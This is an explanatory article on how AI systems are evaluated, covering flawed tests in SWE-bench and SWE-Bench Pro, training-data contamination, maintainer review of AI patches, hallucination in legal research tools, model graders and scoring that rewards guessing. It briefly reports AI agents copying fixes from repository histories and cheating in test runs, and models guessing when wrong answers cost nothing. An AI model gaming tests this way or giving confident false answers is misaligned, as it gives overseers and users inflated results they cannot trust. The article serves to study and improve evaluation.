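*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool for finding such errors. ChatGPT wrote about 30 unusual inputs for each problem, and a program altered them to make about 1,000 more, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus then ran each generated program and the reference solution on the same inputs and compared the results. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6, by the researchers' count,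 to 764. With the added tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. ChatGPT had led Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, by 73.2% to 71.3%, but trailed it by 63.4% to 67.1% on the expanded set.

HumanEval's reference solutions were not reliable either, and 18 of the 164 had defects. One of them was supposed to check whether a date is valid, and included this condition for months with 30 days:

`if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30: return False`

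Python applies `and` before `or`, so this line of the reference solution rejects every date after the 30th, including valid ones such as 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's own tests exposed the mistake.

### How SWE-bench grades a repair

HumanEval's functions are short and stand alone, whereas professional programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that already exist. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) made a test set, *SWE-bench*, from that kind of work. Projects on GitHub keep their code and a record of every past change in a repository. A user who finds a fault or wants a new feature describes it in an issue. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request containing a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. The project's maintainers review the patch and decide whether to merge it into the code.

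One of the issues in SWE-bench concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Django's check on usernames accepted a name that ended in a line break. The check used a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The human fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. A model faces the same task in these steps:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from before the human fix. It does not see the tests.
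2. It searches the code, decides what to change and produces a patch.
3. The grader applies the patch and runs the fail-to-pass tests. These fail on the original code and pass once the human fix is in place.
4. The grader also runs regression tests, which pass both before and after the human fix, to check that the patch has not broken anything else.
5. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

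Two simple tests for the username issue show why the grader needs both kinds:

| Test | Original code | `\Z` patch | Patch that rejects every name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a name ending in a line break | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Accept the name "ana" | Pass | Pass | Fail |

To find tasks, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the new tests with and without the rest of the pull request, and kept only tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

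Half of the tasks have 51 or more regression tests, but 60% have only one fail-to-pass test. On those tasks, whether the issue counts as fixed depends on a single test, written by someone who already had a particular fix in mind.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Some of the tests rejected correct repairs, and some issues were too vague to act on. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. It released these in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), and the set became a standard measure of coding ability in announcements of new models.

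By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks seriously flawed.

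| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

An issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, illustrates the most common flaw. Pyreverse, a part of pylint, draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue is a request for pyreverse to read type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds, so that the diagram shows `a : String`. The human fix included a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but that name isn't in the issue. A patch that draws the diagram correctly but gives its helper a different name crashes the test file at the import line, before any test runs.

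Unstated behaviour often comes from pull requests that resolve several issues at once. One pull request in SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three faults in the function `nthroot_mod`. The task description covers only one of them, a missing root of zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed on the other two.

The 59.4% figure covers only the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model, o3, kept failing them. This choice favored flawed tasks, since a test that rejects correct code makes a task look hard. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more. Even 16.4% is above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had previously estimated. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The audit also missed tasks whose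 tests accept wrong code, because o3 would have passed them every time and OpenAI would not have selected them.

### Contamination

The 82 flawed tasks would cap scores at 83.6% if they were impossible to pass, but models have passed some tasks of this kind. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django, so the model had evidently seen Django's later code or release notes in training.

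Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially prone to it because its issues, fixes and tests all come from popular public repositories. To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. After each turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific detail the other model had revealed, and GPT-5 adjusted its approach. Where the recall looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not leaked the answer. People then read the strong cases that OpenAI published.

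All three models remembered some tasks in detail. Given only the ID of the username task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the change from `$` to `\Z`, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from another fix. OpenAI published examples but no count of the remembered tasks, so the effect on each model's score is unknown. A model that can recite a fix may also have been able to solve the task without remembering it.

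Contamination distorts scores most where the tests are too strict. One task's tests require the name `get_annotation`, which nobody can deduce from an issue about diagrams, so a model that memorized the fix beats one that is better at programming.

Models can also find the answer during the test, because a full copy of a repository contains its later history, including the human fix. Epoch AI deletes the history after the date of the issue and cuts off network access before it runs a model.

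### SWE-Bench Pro and its four kinds of flaw

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to prevent both contamination and unfair tests. Their company, Scale AI, collected 1,865 tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Open to everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Private, for later checks |
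| Commercial | 276 | 18 repositories bought from startups | Private, but with published scores |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. The researchers expected these licences to discourage AI companies from training on the code, though they are only a legal barrier. To make the tests fair, the researchers rewrote the task descriptions, listed the requirements the tests check, and gave the names of any functions or classes the tests call. They also ran the tests several times on each task's human-written fix and dropped tasks with inconsistent results.

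Models did far worse on private commercial code. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. The commercial code may simply be harder, or the models may have seen some of the public code before. Either way, a company that relied on the public score would have badly overestimated how well the models would do on its own private repository.

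OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, after its interrogation method found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. It withdrew the recommendation five months later, on 8 July according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Frontier pass rates on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise probably came from changes in how testers ran the models, since Deng and colleagues' table already has three models above 40%. But a score of 80% made it important to know how many tasks were sound.

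OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit that led to the withdrawal. An automated filter used the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents with access to each repository ran tests and investigated failures, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. It sorted the flaws into four kinds.

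| Flaw | Usual effect on the grade |
|---|---|
| Strict tests require details of the code that the task does not specify | Correct code fails |
| The description omits requirements that the tests check and that a reader could not reasonably infer | Correct code fails |
| Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete code passes |
| The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Code that follows the description fails |

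The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers named them as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. False passes may be harder to spot because, unlike failed tests, they leave no error message to investigate. Reviewers looked only at flagged tasks, so they probably missed some flaws of every kind.

OpenAI has an interest in the result, because its own models are scored on the benchmark. However, an independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable for similar reasons, including tests that require exact class names. These flaws remain even though Scale AI's engineers set out to remove them, which suggests that the source of the tests is the problem. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution, and often after a long discussion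 that the task description leaves out. The reference queries behind SQL benchmarks fail in a similar way, because they record one person's reading of the question.

The top score is also suspiciously high. Leaving aside the low-coverage tasks, 23% to 25% of the public set consists of broken tasks that would tend to fail correct code, yet the best model failed only 19.7% of all tasks, so it must have passed some tasks with unfair tests. It could have guessed a function's name correctly in some cases and remembered the solution in others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A system can satisfy the tests without doing the task. According to the news site InternetUA (2026), the share of runs in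 which agents cheated in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### What maintainers reject

Even a patch that passes fair tests without cheating may not be good enough to use. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared SWE-bench Verified's grades with the decisions of four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 of which had passed the tests, and said whether they would merge each one or request changes. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

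Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human pull requests, all merged by the projects years before. The reviewers did not know which pull requests came from people, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR treated this as the best achievable score and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than those from the tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human pull requests, and the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere between 55% and 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

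The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection:

- The patch did not fix the issue, or had bugs of its own.
- It fixed the issue but broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

Only the first two reasons make a patch incorrect, since a long-winded patch can still do what the issue asks. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to the first reason, basic functional errors. The mix of reasons also varied by model, with GPT-5 having more patches rejected for poor code quality than Anthropic's models did.

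METR also checked for false failures by having maintainers review 31 patches, on 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found a valid fix for only one issue. This result and OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of the tasks are flawed can both be true, because an unfair test does harm only when it rejects a correct patch, and many of these older models' patches were wrong anyway. The sample was also small and not random. One issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

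METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises after reading the maintainers' comments. Better instructions about a project's conventions might have prevented many of the rejections. The review was also unrealistic because the maintainers judged patches for old issues without their usual automatic checks, and some may have recognised human patches that their project had already merged. One condition favoured the models: METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a real contributor would have to supply. The models are also more than a year old. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do, but they show that a test score and an acceptance rate can differ widely.

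### Writing code tests for one's own repository

A team that wants to test a model on the team's own code can use SWE-bench's method and build tasks from past changes to that code. The team should read the original tests before reusing them, because tests like these cause most of the flaws described above.

Tests should check behaviour, not names. For the pylint issue, a fair test would run pyreverse on a small class with a type hint and look for `a : String` in the output. This test would work for any patch, whatever its helper functions are called. If a name does matter, for example because another team's software calls the function, the task description should state it as a requirement.

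The description should state everything that the tests check. The team can enforce this by marking the sentence in the description that justifies each check. If there is no such sentence, the team adds one or deletes the check. Scale AI's experience shows that written requirements alone are not enough, so an engineer who has not seen the original fix should also attempt a sample of the tasks using only the description. If that engineer's working solution fails the tests, the tests are too strict or the description is incomplete.

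Deng and colleagues gave their models the full requirements, so they tested how well the models could carry out a clear specification but not whether they could work out what a colleague meant. Some tasks should therefore keep their original vague wording, as with database questions, and people should grade those.

The tasks and their solutions should stay private. Recent changes to a private repository are unlikely to be in any model's training data, but an agent with access to the repository could still read the fix in its history. The team should follow Epoch AI's practice of removing later history and blocking network access. For public code, Jimenez and colleagues suggest using issues newer than the model's training data. The team can quickly check for contamination by giving the model a task's title without the code and asking for the fix.

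The tests also need to be checked. Over several runs, they should always fail on the original code and pass on the human fix. They should also fail on wrong solutions, and the best source of those is past failures by other models. Liu, Xia and colleagues cut down EvalPlus's tests, keeping just enough to catch every wrong program that other models had written. About 14 tests per problem were almost as effective as 764, with GPT-4 scoring 78.7% on the smaller set and 76.2% on the full one. Tests selected to catch small artificial bugs in the reference solution missed more of GPT-4's wrong programs, so it scored 82.9%.

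Finally, engineers should read a random sample of both the passes and the failures. Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks, and the tests accept 140 of its patches:

| | Tests passed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 140 | 60 |
| Patches that engineers read | 40 | 30 |
| Grading errors they find | 6 wrong patches | 3 right patches |
| Estimated number of right patches | 119 | 6 |

The model's accuracy is 70% when measured by the tests, but the corrected estimate is 62.5% (125 out of 200). For a team that merges every patch that passes, the most important result is that 6 of the 40 sampled patches were wrong. This suggests that 15% of accepted patches are wrong, though the sample is so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 6% to 30%. If the team had used the uncorrected test results to set a confidence threshold, it would have counted all the wrong patches among them as right.

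The engineers should record wrong behaviour separately from poor style, because the two call for different remedies. They should also review some human-written changes mixed in with the model's, without knowing which are which. If they reject a third of the human-written changes, as METR's maintainers did, part of the model's rejection rate reflects how strict the reviewers are.

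## Legal research tools: grading answers that cannot be executed

A computer cannot check a legal answer by executing it. A lawyer who asks whether a client can still sue gets several paragraphs with citations to court decisions, and someone has to read both the answer and the decisions to find out if the answer is right. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, did this for three commercial research tools. They tested versions from spring 2024, so the error rates are out of date, but their questions and grading scheme remain a useful pattern for testing any system that answers in prose.

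Two of the three tools came from Thomson Reuters. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research draws on court decisions and legislation, while Ask Practical Law AI draws only on articles by the company's own lawyers. The third tool was Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. The vendors promoted this method as a remedy for hallucinations, which are false or invented statements by a language model. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". For comparison, the researchers tested GPT-4 without a database.

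### Questions written to expose particular mistakes

Existing legal tests did not show whether a research tool could find the right law and describe it, because some were multiple-choice and others supplied the text to analyse. Magesh and colleagues therefore assembled 202 open-ended questions. They took 20 from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks, and 20 from a bar exam course, and wrote or adapted the other 162.

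| Type | Number | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? | Stating settled law |
| Jurisdiction or time | 70 | Can a private party in the Eighth Circuit sue under the Voting Rights Act? | Choosing the rule for the right court and date |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from a solar panel | Rejecting a mistaken assumption |
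| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a given case? | Looking up a simple fact |

Changes in the law are a particular problem for retrieval. Until 2022, American courts asked whether an abortion restriction placed an "undue burden" on the woman. The Supreme Court then abandoned that test, but legal databases still hold decades of decisions that apply it, and a search for similar wording finds them easily. In a trial run, Lexis+ AI gave the old test as current law.

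The false-premise questions imitate a user who has misunderstood the law. For ten, the researchers took a real decision and asked for a case that held the opposite. Another ten had absurd premises, and two concerned Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed. All 22 premises are false, so a model that rejected every one would get full marks. A team writing such questions for its own domain should mix in some premises that sound wrong but are true.

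The researchers registered the questions publicly before the main test, so they could not select the ones that the tools got wrong. They later reworded 15 of them. Leaving those out lowers the hallucination rates by one to four percentage points.

### Correctness and groundedness

The graders gave each answer up to two labels. The first marked the answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. An answer was incorrect if it contained any false statement, even a minor one. It was a refusal if the tool declined to answer or offered only irrelevant information. All other answers were correct, including true ones that covered only part of the question.

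Correct answers also received a label for groundedness, meaning whether the cited sources support what the answer states. An answer was grounded if every important legal point had an applicable source, ungrounded if a point had none, and misgrounded if it cited a source that does not support the point. The two labels combine into three results, as in these answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

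| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | – | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| No | Incorrect | – | Hallucinated |

The answer that cites *Miranda* is true, because the Supreme Court recognised the right to same-sex marriage in *Obergefell* in 2015. *Miranda* is also a real decision, but it concerns what the police must tell suspects before questioning them, so it doesn't support the answer. A program that only checks whether citations exist would pass this answer. A lawyer who knows the law might also accept it without opening the link, and then cite an irrelevant case in court.

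Even a grader who reads the cited source can miss that a later court overruled it. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and supported it by citing the decision that overturned it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether the source supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the proceedings.

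### Results, and the effect of declining

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 34 of the 202 questions, a marginal risk of 17%. Marginal risk is the share of all questions, including declined ones, that a system answers wrongly, so a tool can lower it by answering fewer questions. Ask Practical Law AI gave only 74 complete answers, and 34 of them were wrong. The last column of the table is close to the selective risk but not identical, because some incomplete answers addressed the question and only lacked a citation.

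Complete answers from Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool were about equally untrustworthy, although Ask Practical Law AI looks twice as safe by marginal risk. A lawyer who put all 202 questions to both would get 40 usable answers from Ask Practical Law AI and 85 from Westlaw's tool. Ask Practical Law AI declined when its articles did not cover a question, which did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

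Results also varied by type of question. Of the 11 questions on recent changes in the law, GPT-4 hallucinated on nine, Westlaw's tool on six and Lexis+ AI on three. Questions with false premises caused less trouble than the researchers had feared. GPT-4 answered 20 of the 22 correctly, while Lexis+ AI accepted the false premise in both questions about Judge Wilgarten and attributed someone else's real decision to him. The grading on these questions was lenient, since a reply that the tool had found no relevant authority counted as correct.

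### How far the graders agreed

Three people graded the answers. A fourth, who had the written instructions but not the first grades, then graded a sample of 48. The two sets of grades matched on 41 answers, or 85.4%.

Some of those matches would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader had assigned the same mix of grades at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. Magesh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77, which implies a chance agreement of about 37%: (0.854 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.77.

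This is good agreement for a difficult task, but the graders still differed on 15% of the sample, nearly as large a share as the 17% of answers that Lexis+ AI hallucinated. Disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out in a total, but other graders might still have moved that 17% by several points. They probably would not have closed the gap between Lexis+ AI's 34 hallucinations and Westlaw's 66.

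### The vendors' objections

According to the legal technology blog LawSites (2024), the first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters objected that it had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions outside its articles, including many of those in the study. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawSites that the company had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw product. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. Length may be one reason, because a single false statement makes a whole answer count as hallucinated, and the Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

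Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, responded for Thomson Reuters that the study included types of question that the company "very rarely or never" sees. Only the vendors know what their customers ask. In Thomson Reuters' own tests on real research questions, two lawyers graded each answer, a more senior lawyer settled disagreements, and accuracy was about 90%. The researchers say they chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the vendors claimed, and not to estimate an error rate for everyday use.

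The objection is a good reason not to treat 33% as the error rate in a typical law firm. But unusual questions do not explain the result, because Westlaw's tool also hallucinated 16 times on the 40 most ordinary ones, which were the bar exam questions and requests for well-known rules such as the fair use factors. Outsiders cannot check the 90% figure, because the vendors have kept their test data private, according to a commentary quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

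LexisNexis disputed the researchers' definition of a hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that they had taken a "wider position" and that the company's promise concerned linked citations, which lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues answer that a tool could keep that promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn accepts that customers care about more than invented cases, but argues that a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer does little harm, since a researcher who reads the cited case will notice. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) suggests that such references may be worse than invented cases, because they look authoritative. How much harm they do depends on whether anyone reads the source. In April 2026, a US appeals court criticised a lawyer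 whose briefs, prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool, cited real cases but contained false quotations. An organisation's own test should count false statements and unsupported citations separately, so it can decide how much each matters.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested newer products on 200 questions that law firms had supplied with reference answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing which product had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the overall score, citation quality for 40%, and presentation for 10%. Three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT scored 74% to 78% overall, compared with 69% for practising lawyers working without AI.

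ChatGPT scored 80% on accuracy, the same as the average for the specialist tools, but the specialist tools scored 6 points higher on citations. Graders awarded each answer zero to three points for accuracy, so a score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were correct. A tool would score 80% if 80 of 100 answers earned three points and 20 earned none, but also if 40 earned three points and 60 earned two, in which case no answer would be substantively wrong. The lawyers had fewer zero scores than the AI products and lost points mainly because their short answers left things out, so a firm that fears wrong answers more than incomplete ones might still prefer the lawyers.

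Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders are missing. The published scores therefore probably overstate how well the industry's tools perform.

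*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) used the Stanford question types to test eight systems built from two search methods and four language models. The questions covered the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or did not support at least one claim. Between 8% and 48% of answers were hallucinated, depending on the system and the body of law. This time, false-premise questions caused many hallucinations, particularly in an extra set written by legal experts.

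The error rate depends heavily on whether claims or answers are counted. On the GDPR, a system that combined keyword search with GPT-5 got 1.5% of its claims wrong, but its answers averaged 18 claims, and 20.1% of them contained at least one error. The labels also look unreliable in places. On the civil code, 16.6% of the same system's answers contained a claim that the evidence contradicted, but 8.3% contained one that the evidence either contradicted or failed to support. The second category includes the first, so its figure cannot be smaller if both counts use the same labels.

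Newer models do not always invent fewer cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. The share of citations that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), the models invented or misquoted 66.9% of their references to precedents, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes. None of these evaluations covers the products that replaced Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research.

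### Language models as graders

Expert grading is slow. The Vals AI study needed about 2,000 gradings because it had five sets of answers to 200 questions and two graders for each answer. A faster alternative is to give a language model the question, the answer, a reference answer and the scoring rules, and ask it for a grade.

Magesh and colleagues decided against using a model to grade the answers. They thought that models could not reliably distinguish what a court decided from its remarks in passing. Also, the reason an answer was wrong often lay in a later case or a change in the law that the cited document did not mention, so a model that saw only the answer and its source could not detect the error.

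Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested how well models check citations. They planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and added model-written summaries of cases, for a total of 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them faulty. An agent running on GPT-5, with access to legal search tools, caught 84.4% of the faulty ones, a measure called recall. Its F1 score, which combines recall (*R*) with the share of its warnings that were justified (*P*), was only 55.0%:

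F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Solving for *P* gives about 41%, so roughly six in ten warnings were false alarms. The agent caught 83.2% of citations to cases that did not support the claim, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Some failures occurred because the agent could not look up the information it needed. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues more generally that reported hallucination rates in law depend on how complete the grader's reference database is.

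In medicine, model graders often agree with experts, but the rate of agreement varies widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found agreement rates from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. One grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A team can make a grader look much better by counting agreement with any one expert instead of with the majority.

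Agreement also depends on what the grader judges. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) had three models grade chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, and a majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than the best single model. The vote's kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 for "Embellishes" to 0.97 for "No Referral", so an average over all criteria would hide the weak agreement on "Embellishes". In law, *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a model grader with four legal experts on 50 cases and found a kappa of 0.452 for the predicted outcome. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but a widely used scale reserves that term for values above 0.60.

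A grader can be consistent without being accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found graders that gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again but strongly favoured either the first or the second of two answers because of its position. Graders may also prefer longer answers regardless of quality, which is a serious flaw in law because longer answers have more room for error.

### Checking a model grader against experts

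A team that wants to use a model grader should first have experts grade a random sample of the system's real answers, with two experts independently grading at least some of them. The experts' agreement with each other sets the standard for the model. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applied this approach to 54 model graders. The grades from 36 of them correlated strongly with people's grades, but only 27 of those 36 also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.801). Correlation alone is a weak test because a grader that always scores answers one point too high still correlates perfectly with the experts.

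The team can use part of the sample to improve the grader's instructions, but should measure agreement on the rest. Suppose that this part has 200 answers, of which the experts judged 180 right and 20 wrong:

| | Experts: right | Experts: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 170 | 6 |
| Model rejects | 10 | 14 |

The model agrees with the experts on 184 answers, or 92%, but a grader that passed everything would agree on 90%. Kappa is 0.59 for the model and 0 for that grader. However, kappa can also be low when agreement is high if nearly all answers have the same label, which is why *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports other measures instead. It is safest to publish the whole table, which here shows that the model missed 6 of the 20 wrong answers and rejected 10 of the 180 right ones.

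Because the 30% miss rate is based on only 20 wrong answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The team can narrow this range by having experts grade more answers of the kinds that often go wrong, such as those about recent changes in the law. When it estimates the overall error rate, it should weight these extra answers by how often such answers occur in actual use.

Planting errors is another easy way to test the grader. The team can take answers that experts have approved and replace a supporting citation with a real but irrelevant one, as in the *Miranda* example, or replace a current case with an overruled one. It can also pad a wrong answer with true but useless sentences to see if the grade rises. If the grader compares pairs of answers, the team should present each pair in both orders. It should repeat all these checks whenever the grading model or the system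 under test changes. The grading model should not also supply the system's confidence scores, because any mistake it cannot detect would then get a high score and a passing grade.

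## SimpleQA with stated penalties: how the cost of an error sets the threshold

A grader can establish which answers are right, but an organisation still has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Most benchmarks treat the two as equally bad. On SWE-bench, for example, a model that submits no patch scores zero, and so does a model whose patch breaks the program. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026) that such scoring encourages models to guess. They propose open rubrics, which are prompts that state how answers will be scored, including the penalty for a wrong answer.

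### Why guessing pays when errors are free

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* points on average and declining earns nothing, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses outscores one that admits it doesn't know.

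An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much accuracy alone can conceal. OpenAI published these results for two of its models:

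| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

On SimpleQA, o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but 76% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 54% for the other model. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, their scores per 100 questions are 24 − 75*L* and 22 − 26*L*, respectively. So gpt-5-thinking-mini, which answers fewer questions, scores higher once *L* exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04.

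The wrong answers originate in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show in the preprint that after this stage, a model makes false statements at least roughly twice as often as it would fail to tell valid statements from false ones. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a date that appears only once in the text is hard to distinguish from an invented one. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, then according to the theory, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

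### From the cost of an error to a threshold

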